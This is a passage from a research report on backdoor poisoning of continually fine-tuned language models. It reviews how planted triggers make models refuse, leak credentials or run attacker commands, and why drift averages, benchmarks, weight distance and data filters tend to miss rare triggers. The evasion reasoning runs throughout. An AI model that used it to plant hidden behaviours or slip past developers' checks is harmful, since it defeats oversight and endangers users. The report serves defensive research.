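In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments most similar to a sequence of updates. They taught three small models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to respond to a trigger with an apology and a refusal. They poisoned 40% of the training examples, far more than an outsider could expect to supply to a large stream of training data.

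Two rounds of clean fine-tuning followed. The first used the same task as the poison, judging whether a text was positive or negative. The second used mostly math and programming problems, with 2,000 clean examples of the first task mixed in for the two larger models.

Cui and colleagues summarize the damage to ordinary backdoors as a 50% to 70% loss of effectiveness, but their detailed results vary much more. With a simple trigger of rare tokens, the first round cut the success rate from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and from 46% to zero in the largest. The same experiment with a different trigger gave these results:

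| Model | At release | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 100% | 4% | 17% |

In the first two models, most of the backdoor's decline came in round two, when most of the training data was unrelated to the poisoned task. In the third, the backdoor had almost disappeared after round one, then partly returned without any new poison. The rise could be noise, but a developer who sees a behavior disappear after one update shouldn't assume it won't return.

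Backdoors that attackers specifically design to persist did far better, both here and in the work of Zhan and colleagues.

Cui and colleagues also tested replay and freezing, two methods that developers use to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills. Replay mixes examples from an old task into the training data for a new one, and freezing leaves some of the weights unchanged. After the second round, the backdoor worked on 67% of triggered prompts without these methods and on 100% with either one.

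The replayed examples were clean. They probably helped the backdoor because it was attached to the old task, so keeping the model good at that task also preserved much of what the backdoor depended on. Freezing lowered the model's accuracy on programming problems to 9.8%, compared with about 46% without freezing. The researchers ran this comparison on only one model, with a backdoor designed to persist, so it doesn't show how much replay or freezing would help an ordinary backdoor.

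Replay could be worse in a stream than this experiment suggests, because a developer who replays last month's interactions may also replay the poison among them. The model would then train on the same poisoned records in several updates without the attacker resubmitting them.

### Backdoors that pass through several kinds of training

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made the persistence of backdoors a prominent safety question with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt contained one year and exploitable code when it contained the following year. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behavior reliably. Adversarial training, which trains the model on prompts that provoke bad behavior, sometimes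 taught it to recognize the trigger more precisely.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that a developer can't assume safety training will remove a backdoor. Backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves through fine-tuning, so their experiments don't show how easily an outsider could plant one.

More recent work on agents has separated the effects of different kinds of training. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models that made them upload a file of credentials when they read a certain comment in the code. They then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks:

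| Model size | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. But when the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the session, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is a difference of only six out of 100 test prompts, and the researchers don't know whether the increase would happen again.

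A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the probability of actions the model takes during training. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never uploads the credentials, so training cannot penalize the upload. Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, companies that update their models through reinforcement learning on live use, as Cursor did, would directly weaken a rare backdoor only when someone encounters the trigger and the resulting action earns a bad reward.

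Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive every later stage of clean training. In their strongest setting, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before these stages, the average was 30.2%, and the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective because it taught the model the agent conversation format in which it could issue the command.

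The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, while the average success rate for single attempts was 50.9%. If every attempt on every prompt had a 50.9% chance, almost every prompt would have at least one success in 32. The observed figure is lower, which means that the command was common on some prompts and absent or very rare on others. For the rare-string trigger, the rate was 1.8% for single attempts and 10.5% over 32 attempts.

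The rate over 32 attempts is relevant to an attacker who wants to compromise any one machine among many, because that attacker needs only an occasional success. For a single user who encounters the trigger once, the chance of harm is closer to the single-attempt rate.

The 0.1% poison rate amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to teach a model to output gibberish. The documents were short, about 200 tokens each, but totaled around 100 million tokens. These results are strong evidence that a backdoor can persist through several kinds of clean training, but they don't show that a few hundred documents would produce a backdoor that persists.

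### A simple model of a poisoned stream

A small calculation shows how accumulation and fading could combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each update keeps a fraction *r* of the effect that earlier poison had, and new poison adds an amount *k*. Then

$$E_{\text{new}} = r\,E_{\text{old}} + k$$

The effect stops growing when the amount lost in each update equals the amount added. At that point *E* = *rE* + *k*, which gives

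$$E = \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the effect settles at 50. It is 5 after the first update, 9.5 after the second, about 33 after the tenth and almost 50 after the fiftieth.

In the fifty-update attack, *k* = 5 could stand for five records per update that each add one point. An attacker who put all 250 records into one update would start with 250 points, five times the maximum from spreading them out. The effect would then shrink by a tenth with every update and fall below 50 after 16 updates, while an attacker who adds five records to every update can hold it near 50 for as long as the poisoning continues.

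The result depends heavily on *r*:

| Share kept per update (*r*) | Settles at | After 50 poisoned updates | After 50 more clean updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 197 | 119 |
| 1 | Never settles | 250 | 250 |

This calculation assumes a constant *r*, which means that the effect shrinks by the same percentage in every update. In Pythia, however, the effect decayed quickly at first and then slowly. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that models forget facts in a similar pattern, which followed a power law.

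The shape of the decay can determine whether the effect levels off. Suppose each update adds a dose of five points, which then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of its age, counting the current update as age one. The total is about 64 points after 50 updates and 134 after 200. It grows without limit whenever forgetting follows a power law with an exponent of 1 or less. Halder and colleagues also derive an influence that grows as a power law in training time, although their theory concerns poison without a trigger.

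A single exposure doesn't always add the same amount either. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked the trace that one copy of a document left in OLMo 2, an open language model. Between 21% and 82% of the peak effect survived to the end of training, and documents seen later kept more of it because less training followed. Yet the early documents were about as detectable at the end as the late ones, so their effect must have peaked higher. In the calculation, *k* would then change over time. These traces are only a rough guide to backdoors, since remembering a document is different from acting on it.

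The Llama runs with 20 poisoned examples contradict the calculation more directly. In the equation, a fixed amount of poison always works better late, because its effect has less time to fade, but in these runs poisoning early worked better. Attack success also tends to rise steeply around a threshold, so doubling the points in the calculation wouldn't double how often the backdoor works. A stream could keep an effect just below the threshold for months, and a few more records could then make it visible.

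Finally, *r* depends on what the clean updates contain. A hundred or fewer examples that oppose the planted behavior can remove most of it, and supervised training on the same kind of task can remove much of it more slowly. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, 150 steps of reinforcement learning removed almost none of it. A developer who updates a model mainly through reinforcement learning therefore has little reason to expect a backdoor with a rare trigger to fade between poisoned updates.

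## Why average drift measurements barely change

A backdoor may not fade with further fine-tuning, so developers need to look for it. The natural approach is to compare each new checkpoint with an earlier one that passed review. Most of these comparisons average the differences over many inputs. This works well for detecting broad changes, but a backdoor with a rare trigger affects the model's behavior on so few inputs that the average barely changes.

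### What developers can measure

The most direct measure is average drift from the vetted checkpoint, in KL divergence. A benchmark score is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a standard test. In an A/B test, the developer gives some users the new checkpoint and others the old one, then compares how often each group keeps the model's work or complains about it. Weight distance is the distance between the two sets of weights, treated as points in a space with billions of dimensions.

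Drift, benchmark scores and A/B results are averages over inputs. They work well for detecting changes that affect many inputs, such as the fall in Composer's editing rate that Jackson and colleagues caught. Weight distance doesn't depend on inputs, so it has different weaknesses.

### The trigger's share of the average

Let *p* be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. Let *D*_clean be the average divergence on inputs without the trigger and *D*_trig the average on inputs with it. The overall average is then

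$$D_{\text{avg}} = (1-p)\,D_{\text{clean}} + p\,D_{\text{trig}}$$

If the backdoor is precise, its whole effect is in *D*_trig, which counts only in proportion to *p*.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how small that can be. Suppose the vetted checkpoint would give a certain response to a triggered prompt with a probability of one in a billion, and the updated model gives it almost every time. The updated model hardly ever gives any other response, so the others add almost nothing to the divergence on that prompt, which is

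$$D_{\text{trig}} \approx \ln\frac{1}{10^{-9}} = 20.7 \text{ nats.}$$

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the benign part of the update produces an average divergence of 2 nats. The backdoor contributes 0.00001 × 20.7 nats, or about 0.0002 nats, which is 0.01% of the average.

No realistic test could detect such a small contribution. Divergence varies widely between prompts. If its standard deviation is 5 nats, an average over 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 5/√10,000, or 0.05 nats, which is about 240 times the backdoor's contribution. Shrinking the standard error to the size of the contribution would take nearly 600 million prompts. Even then, the developer would see an average of 2.0002 nats without knowing that the honest update alone would have produced 2.0000.

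A more surprising response hardly makes the change in average drift easier to detect, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the improbability. If the vetted checkpoint had given the response a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, *D*_trig would only double. Measuring per token instead of per response doesn't help either, because the ratio stays the same. With 500 tokens in every response, the 2 nats become 0.004 and the 20.7 become 0.041.

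Measuring divergence in the opposite direction can make the backdoor even harder to see. A developer might store the vetted checkpoint's responses and compute their probability under the new model, which avoids generating new responses for every update. This measures the divergence of the old model from the new one. If the new model gives the planted response 99% of the time and otherwise answers as before, *D*_trig is only 4.6 nats in this direction, compared with 20.5 in the direction used above.

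A backdoor that works only occasionally produces even less divergence. Hu and colleagues' agents ran the attacker's command in 1.8% of single attempts when the trigger was a rare string. If the vetted checkpoint's probability of running the command were again one in a billion, that success rate would give a divergence of about 0.28 nats. This is well below the 2 nats of ordinary drift in the example, so the average might not look alarming even if every test prompt contained the trigger.

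The same dilution affects user metrics. Suppose users complain in 10% of sessions, and everyone who encounters the trigger complains. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 sessions, the complaint rate rises from 10% to 10.0009%. The A/B test of Composer 1.5 found 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. From a base of 10%, that would be a drop of 0.313 percentage points, about 350 times the size of the trigger's effect. An agent that quietly leaks credentials while finishing the user's task may not cause any complaints.

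### Whether the test contains the trigger

In many tests the trigger never appears. The chance that a random sample of *n* prompts contains at least one trigger is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For 10,000 prompts and a trigger in one prompt out of 100,000, this is 9.5%. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 prompts.

Even when a sample contains one triggered prompt, the average drift rises by only about 0.002 nats, less than a twentieth of the standard error. A developer who looks only at the average will therefore miss the backdoor.

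The chance of including the trigger also depends on whether the developer draws new prompts for each test. Thirty fresh samples of 10,000 prompts have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A fixed set of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance, and reusing it for all thirty tests doesn't improve that. If the trigger isn't in the set, *D*_avg equals *D*_clean exactly, however extreme the planted behavior is. Fixed sets are popular because they make scores comparable from one update to the next.

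The share of triggers in a test can also be very different from the share in real use. On a service with ten million conversations a week, a trigger that appears in one out of every 100,000 conversations would come up about 100 times. If the trigger is the name of one customer's internal project, those 100 conversations could all belong to that customer, while no public test set contains the name.

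### What a drift limit allows

A developer could set a limit ε on average drift and reject any update that exceeds it. Divergence is never negative, so *D*_clean can at best be zero, and the limit guarantees only that

$$D_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

With a trigger in one prompt out of 100,000, an average limit of 0.1 nats allows up to 10,000 nats of drift on triggered prompts, but the planted response needs only 20.7 nats. To rule it out, the developer would have to set the limit at about 0.0002 nats, a ten-thousandth of the drift from the honest update in the example. Almost no useful update would pass that limit.

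Some training methods build a similar restriction into the loss, as a penalty on divergence from a reference model:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{avg}}$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the developer computes *D*_avg over a separate collection of typical prompts, the backdoor adds at most 0.0002λ to the loss, so the penalty barely discourages it.

A penalty computed on the training examples themselves is more effective because they include the poisoned prompts. Adding clean data then dilutes the poison's loss and its penalty equally. Suppose the model can give only the planted response or a normal one, and training runs until the total loss on the poisoned prompt stops falling. The model then gives the planted response almost every time with a penalty weight of λ = 0.01, 88% of the time with λ = 0.05, and 48% of the time with λ = 0.1. This fits the finding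 by Pathmanathan and colleagues that a weaker penalty made models easier to poison.

But the calculation would be the same for a harmless response that was new to the model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment but also made it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differed from what they already did. The paper also cites earlier work in which a small amount of training without the penalty brought the misalignment back.

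The loss that Hilel and colleagues used also ties the model to a fixed copy of itself, but the model still learned the invented facts and false news.

### Evidence from poisoned models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured a backdoored language model's average drift from a vetted checkpoint. Two papers from November 2026 come close. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary backdoors cause a large KL divergence between one model's outputs for harmful requests with and without the trigger, but this compares two prompts, not two checkpoints. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored models with the model they came from, but used KL divergence only to rank candidate triggers. The claim about average drift therefore rests on the arithmetic and on indirect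 evidence from other averages.

The most detailed evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who tested the Pythia model trained on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining against the original on eight benchmarks. The differences averaged −0.04 points, and the largest was one percentage point, on a test of logical reasoning. On that test, the researchers' own score for the original model was 1.5 points higher than the published one, so repeating the measurement changed the result more than the poison did.

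The benchmarks were run after 995 further steps of clean training, when the backdoor had already weakened, so the scores don't show what a test right after the poisoning would have found. But clean accuracy, which was tracked during the poisoning, didn't change.

In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the scores changed a great deal, but not in a way that would help a developer. The experiments compared the original Llama model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on 1,000 clean examples and the other on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

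| Test | Original | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Harder science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Everyday physics, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Scores dropped partly because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, and the models had trouble answering with a letter. The clean model lost more than the poisoned one on all three knowledge tests, possibly because its training data was less varied. A developer who took falling scores as a sign of poisoning would have rejected the clean model first. The poisoned model did refuse more harmless requests, but each test had only 100 questions, so chance could explain a gap of ten points.

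In their feedback experiments, Hilel and colleagues also found little change in scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge. Zephyr scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the most successful attack with invented facts. In the false-news experiment, the score stayed near 60% for every mixture of ratings. Adding ordinary ratings changed it slightly, but adding poisoned ones did not.

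Petrowitsch and colleagues measured the planted behavior itself, with and without the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a recent open model from Alibaba, in five ways:

| Planted behavior | Trigger | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a hostile sentence | A rare tag | 100% | 1% |
| Bringing up whales | A rare tag | 94% | 0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | A rare word | 95% | 0% |
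| Bringing up whales | Any mention of classical music | 79% | 2% |
| Criticizing a public figure | Any mention of that person | 100% | 1% |

The behavior almost never appeared without its trigger, even though poison made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than an outsider could supply to a large stream.

The models could still have changed on ordinary text. The first whale model never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts, but it had become slightly more likely to. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared two models' predictions on 1,000 ordinary texts and counted how often each word was among those whose scores rose most. "Whale" ranked first. Counting reveals a small shift that recurs in many places, whereas a KL average gives it almost no weight next to the larger changes from normal training.

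An attacker who controls the training can remove this trace. When Petrowitsch and colleagues also penalized whale-related words on clean prompts in the loss, the highest-ranked of those words fell to rank 8,582. Someone who only supplies data can't change the loss, though an insider could. It is also unclear whether the trace would appear in a data stream where poison might be a tiny fraction of the total, since they did not test smaller shares.

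Safety evaluations can miss accidental conditional behavior for the same reason. Dubiński and colleagues started with versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, then trained them on helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The models gave fewer misaligned answers in the standard evaluation as this training increased, and a developer relying on that evaluation would have concluded that the problem was fixed. But when the system prompt was about coding, misaligned answers persisted even after 10,000 conversations. Other coding-related contexts also raised the rate.

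### Fixed and moving references

All of these comparisons need a reference, and in a stream of updates the reference can change. Cursor, for example, checked each version of Composer for significant regressions from the one before. Comparing consecutive versions helps catch a bad update quickly, but it can miss gradual change. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers a benchmark score by less than one point. If fifty updates each lowered the score by 0.9 points, all of them would pass, and the score would fall by 45 points in total. If the developer instead compared each update with the original vetted checkpoint, the second update would fail.

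KL divergence makes the problem worse, because the divergences of successive updates don't add up to the total. Take the planted response from the earlier example and suppose that fifty poisoned updates raise its probability from one in a billion to 99%, multiplying its odds by about 1.66 each time. On triggered prompts, the two references give very different results:

| Comparison | Divergence on triggered prompts |
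|---|---|
| Final model against the vetted checkpoint | 20.5 nats |
| Largest single update against the one before | 0.03 nats |
| All fifty updates against the one before, added together | 0.25 nats |

The difference arises because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability after the update. An update that raises the response's probability from one in a billion to one in a million makes it a thousand times more likely but adds only 0.000006 nats to the divergence. By the time the response is common enough to matter, each update changes its probability only modestly. A developer who compares only neighboring checkpoints could therefore test the exact trigger after every update and never measure a divergence above 0.03 nats.

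A fixed reference solves this problem, but triggered prompts are still rare. The reference makes a triggered prompt stand out only if the test contains one, and the average still multiplies the 20.5 nats by *p*.

Fixed references also become less useful with age. Legitimate updates keep moving the model away from the vetted checkpoint, and this growing drift makes a backdoor harder to distinguish. Eventually the developer will want to vet a newer checkpoint and use that instead. If the new checkpoint already contains the backdoor, the divergence on triggered prompts drops from 20.5 nats to almost nothing, and later comparisons won't detect the planted behavior. The reference copy in a training loss has the same weakness. Hilel and colleagues kept theirs fixed for a single round, but if a developer replaces it with the latest model before every round, the loss no longer pulls the model back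 toward the original.

### Distance between weights

Weight distance is measured without test prompts, so it includes the backdoor's effect even if the trigger is rare. But that effect is hard to detect because the rest of the update is much larger. Suppose the clean examples move the weights by a distance of 1, and the poison adds a movement of 0.1 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total distance is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so the poison has increased it by only 0.5%.

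Clean updates differ from one another by much more than that. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how far clean fine-tuning moved the weights of three small models, each with fewer than 500 million of them. The individual measurements varied around the typical value as follows:

| Model | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 4% below | 5% above |
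| GPT-2-medium | 15% below | 20% above |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40% below | 27% above |

The poison in the example would exceed the narrowest of these ranges only if it moved the weights about 31% as far as all the honest data together. In Qwen, it would have to move them 79% as far.

The learning rate also affects the distance. Khilar built a detector that looks for unusual changes in the weights. It raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every update to a typical size removed the false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. This suggests that the size of an update carried little information about the backdoor.

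Distance is also a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. Khilar added random noise to the early layers of backdoored models. The noise was as large as a normal clean update (about 0.06% to 0.11% of the length of the original weights), but attack success and clean accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the internal units of a backdoored model along with the weights that connect them. The weights then looked completely different from the original model's, but the outputs were exactly the same.

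The direction of a weight change is more informative than its size. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that the main directions of a weight difference correspond to newly learned behaviors. Khilar could usually identify part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone, though only in small models trained on one artificial task in which an eighth of the prompts contained the trigger. A developer who reduces the weight difference to a single distance loses the information about direction.

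### When the average does move

A backdoor can measurably raise average drift if its trigger is common enough. With the numbers used above, a trigger in one prompt out of 200 raises the average by about 0.09 nats, nearly twice the standard error. The developer would still have to know roughly how much drift the clean data should cause, which is hard when every update contains different data.

Accidents are more likely than attacks to involve common triggers, because nobody has chosen the trigger to be rare. The Nerdy setting behind ChatGPT's goblins, for example, accounted for 2.5% of responses. An attacker could also pick a common trigger, such as a popular programming language, but many users would run into the planted behavior and some would report it.

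A backdoor also becomes more visible if it leaks to inputs without the exact trigger, because the backdoored model then differs from a clean one on a larger share of inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden backdoors, describes two forms of leakage. The backdoor may respond to slight variations of the trigger, or it may change the model's output on inputs that don't contain the trigger at all.

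Leakage can contribute more to the average than the trigger does. Suppose phrases similar to the trigger appear in 0.1% of prompts, a hundred times as often as the trigger itself, and near-trigger accuracy is 60%. The model then gives the planted response to 40% of those prompts, which makes their divergence about 7.6 nats. They add 0.0076 nats to the average, 37 times as much as the trigger. But that is only about 15% of the standard error, so a backdoor can be imprecise without showing up in average drift.

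Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with LoRA, and this version complied with 73% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 5% when it was absent. This leak would be obvious in a test made up of harmful requests, but it would probably barely change the average across ordinary conversations, where such requests are rare.

The timing of the test also matters. Clean training soon made the Pythia backdoor more precise, so a developer who ran detailed tests only once a month might test after the backdoor had stopped affecting inputs without the trigger, even if the trigger still worked.

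## Screening and limiting the data before each update

A backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes average drift, so developers have good reason to stop poison before a model trains on it. They can discard suspicious records, rewrite them, track where they came from, cap how many come from one source, or wait before using them. Each of these measures makes an attack harder but loses some useful data or takes time.

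### What a filter can catch

A content filter checks each record and discards harmful or suspicious ones, often using a language model to judge the text. An anomaly filter compares records with normal data and discards unusual ones, such as those in which a word appears far more often than it should.

If a filter catches a share *c* of poisoned records and an attack needs *N* of them to reach the model, the attacker must submit *N*/(1 − *c*) poisoned records. When *N* is 250, the attacker must submit 25,000 if the filter catches 99% and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%.

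Banerjee and Aarne make the same calculation for pretraining. A filter that catches 99.9% of the poison forces an attacker to write a thousand times as much, but that is still only 0.00029% of the training text for a model with five trillion weights. Filters should work better on a stream of new data. For the example service with ten million conversations a week, 250,000 poisoned records would be 2.5% of a week's total, which an attacker could hardly submit unnoticed.

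If the same filter wrongly flags 1% of honest records, it discards about 100,000 honest conversations a week. With 250 poisoned records in the stream, only about one flagged record in 400 is poisoned, so checking the flagged records by hand would be slow and would mostly turn up honest ones.

The calculation also assumes that the filter misses poisoned records at random. Real filters tend to miss particular kinds of records, and an attacker who finds one such kind can submit 250 records of that kind.

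### Poison that passes the filters

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, created poisoned data of this kind. They had a model answer ordinary questions briefly while favoring a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, then discarded the answers that revealed the preference, so the remaining data looked like a collection of short answers. Models trained on this data still tended to name the target when asked for their favorites, even when the model that wrote the answers came from a different company.

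The researchers tested eleven defenses, one of which was a control that removed examples at random. The success rates below are for GPT-4.1 mini, averaged over four targets:

| Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Drops 10% of the examples | 60% |
| Word frequency | Flags words that are more common than in ordinary instruction data | 63% |
| Word frequency, informed | Compares with a clean version of the same dataset | 61% |
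| Judge model | Looks for suspicious themes, then removes matching examples | 54% |
| Judge model, informed | Knows the target and how the attack works | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewrites every answer | 33% |
| Activation clustering | Looks for separate groups of examples | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | Looks for examples that stand out in one direction | 63% |
| SPECTRE | A more robust version of the same idea | 58% |
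| Isolation forest | Looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest | 57% |
| Trained classifier | Learned from real poisoned examples of the same attacks | 32% |

The word filters and judges caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share that they wrongly flagged in clean data. But both caught every poisoned example in a conventional dataset with an odd trigger word, so filters are still worth having against conspicuous poison.

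Paraphrasing nearly halved the attack's success on this model, though Draganov and colleagues describe the gains as marginal. It didn't help reliably, since the attack's success rose from 36% to 52% when the target was the United Kingdom. Most settings were run only once, so some of these differences are probably noise.

The attack also worked as a backdoor, with the favoritism appearing mainly when a prompt mentioned a certain subject. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this version. Related subjects also partly triggered it.

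Banerjee and Aarne cite the paper by Draganov and colleagues under an earlier title, which called data-level defenses insufficient. Draganov and colleagues have since changed the title to say that poisoning can survive such defenses, which fits the evidence better. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned, and in the backdoor test, half were. Success also depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few hundred poisoned examples would probably have no effect in a large stream.

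Attackers therefore seem to face a trade-off. Poison that openly demonstrates a behavior works in small numbers but contains content a filter can detect, while the poison that passed these filters had to make up a large share of the data. The trade-off isn't strict, however. The number lists of Clarke and colleagues contained no German, yet about 500 of them among 100,000 clean ones were enough for the model to start learning the behavior.

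### Judging records one at a time

Most filters score each record separately, which can't work when a record's effect depends on the rest of the dataset. In homeopathic learning, the same number list is harmless in one training set and part of a backdoor in another, so a filter can't tell whether the list is harmful by examining it alone.

A filter can instead examine the whole dataset. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (October 2026) cites work that finds subliminal examples in otherwise benign datasets, and a method that looks for the signal in a model's average internal representation of a dataset. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer, which is now too pessimistic, at least for subliminal learning.

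Data attribution takes a known behavior and traces it back to the training examples that caused it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on number lists that carried a preference for an animal. The simplest scores a training example *z* by

$$\text{score}(z) = \cos\big(\nabla L(z),\ \nabla L(\text{behavior})\big)$$

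The score is high when the two gradients point the same way, so a training step on the example also makes the behavior more likely. Zhan and colleagues used a similar comparison to explain why some clean data weakens a backdoor.

The best of the three methods, which also corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions, gave mixed results. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the 10% of tokens with the highest scores were enough to teach the full preference for dogs. The ranking was less accurate for elephants, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Dropping examples was less effective than ignoring individual tokens, possibly because the signal sits in a few tokens scattered over many examples. In a 7-billion-weight model, dropping examples barely worked.

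Attribution also requires someone to identify the behavior first, and Weckbecker and colleagues computed the scores on a model that had already learned it. The method is therefore better suited to removing poisoned records after the behavior is discovered than to screening new records.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources. One of their examples is a developer who trains a model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger. They haven't tested the suggestion, but deleting the names from all their number-list examples eliminated the effect.

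A developer could replace user names, dates and account labels in a data stream with neutral placeholders. The developer couldn't do this for a project name or file path that the model needs for its task, and it wouldn't help against a trigger that is a topic.

### Rewriting records before training

A developer can also have another model rewrite every record to try to remove any poison, then train on the rewritten versions. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) give the rewriting model three harmless examples that resemble the record and instruct it to remove any malicious content.

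Their argument for the harmless examples uses Bayes's theorem:

$$\frac{P(\text{benign} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{benign})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{malicious})} \times \frac{P(\text{benign})}{P(\text{malicious})}$$

Halloran and Bhatt assume that harmless examples are more likely to accompany benign text than malicious text. The first ratio on the right is then greater than 1, so adding the examples makes a benign rewrite more likely. The argument doesn't determine how large the improvement will be.

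In tests on five backdoor attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the method cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. A plain request to paraphrase lowered it to 41.0%, so most of the benefit came from rewriting of any kind. The harmless examples mattered more in a separate test of poison without a trigger, where 100 of 5,000 training examples were malicious. The models complied with an average of 69% of harmful requests without a defense, 62% after plain paraphrasing and 31% after the full method.

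In the backdoor tests, 400 of the 800 training examples were poisoned. A stream with a few hundred poisoned records among millions could be easier to protect, because a rewriter that neutralized 90% of 250 poisoned records would leave 25, fewer than many attacks need. Nobody has tested this. A rewriter that keeps a record's topic will also keep the trigger when the topic itself is the trigger.

Rewriting made preparation, training and testing take 38.5% longer in total. To test whether it impaired useful learning, Halloran and Bhatt trained the models on a clean instruction dataset, with and without rewriting. With rewriting, average scores on seven benchmarks were unchanged for one model and 0.3 to 1.5 points higher for the other three.

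This is encouraging, but the benchmarks measure general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. A stream is supposed to teach a model what its users want, such as how one team names its files, and a rewriter could easily remove such details. Rewriting also fits poorly with reinforcement learning on live use. If a user accepts an answer and the rewriter then changes it, the model is rewarded for text that the user never saw.

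A model that rewrites training data can be a source of poison. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model's preference for an animal can spread to a model trained on its faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicts that preference. The evidence comes mainly from pairs of identical models, so a rewriter from a different family may be safer. The paper suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it.

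### Recording where data came from

A provenance record shows where a piece of training data came from and what has happened to it since. For a conversation, it could list the account, the time, the checkpoint that answered, and any web pages or tools whose text entered the session. If someone later discovers a malicious account, the developer can use these records to find everything that account contributed and every checkpoint trained on that data. The records don't show whether a user was acting in good faith.

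Banerjee and Aarne make no recommendations specifically for user-generated training data, which they discuss only in their footnote on manipulated ratings. Their general recommendations still apply to it:

- Record the source and time of each item and, for synthetic data, which model wrote it.
- Log every filter and change applied to the data.
- Use storage that resists tampering, and require more than one person to approve changes to a dataset.
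- Check data from outside suppliers more strictly.
- Keep the filters secret, and divide knowledge of them among several teams.
- Plant known malicious samples from time to time to confirm that the filters still catch them.

Most of these measures protect against insiders or help investigate an attack afterwards. They do less against a user who submits poisoned conversations through the normal interface, because that user doesn't need access to the dataset. Secret filters are the main exception, since they make it harder for the user to learn what gets through.

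Banerjee and Aarne also advise special scrutiny for data written by the model being trained, because subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model. In a continual fine-tuning stream, that model writes nearly every answer.

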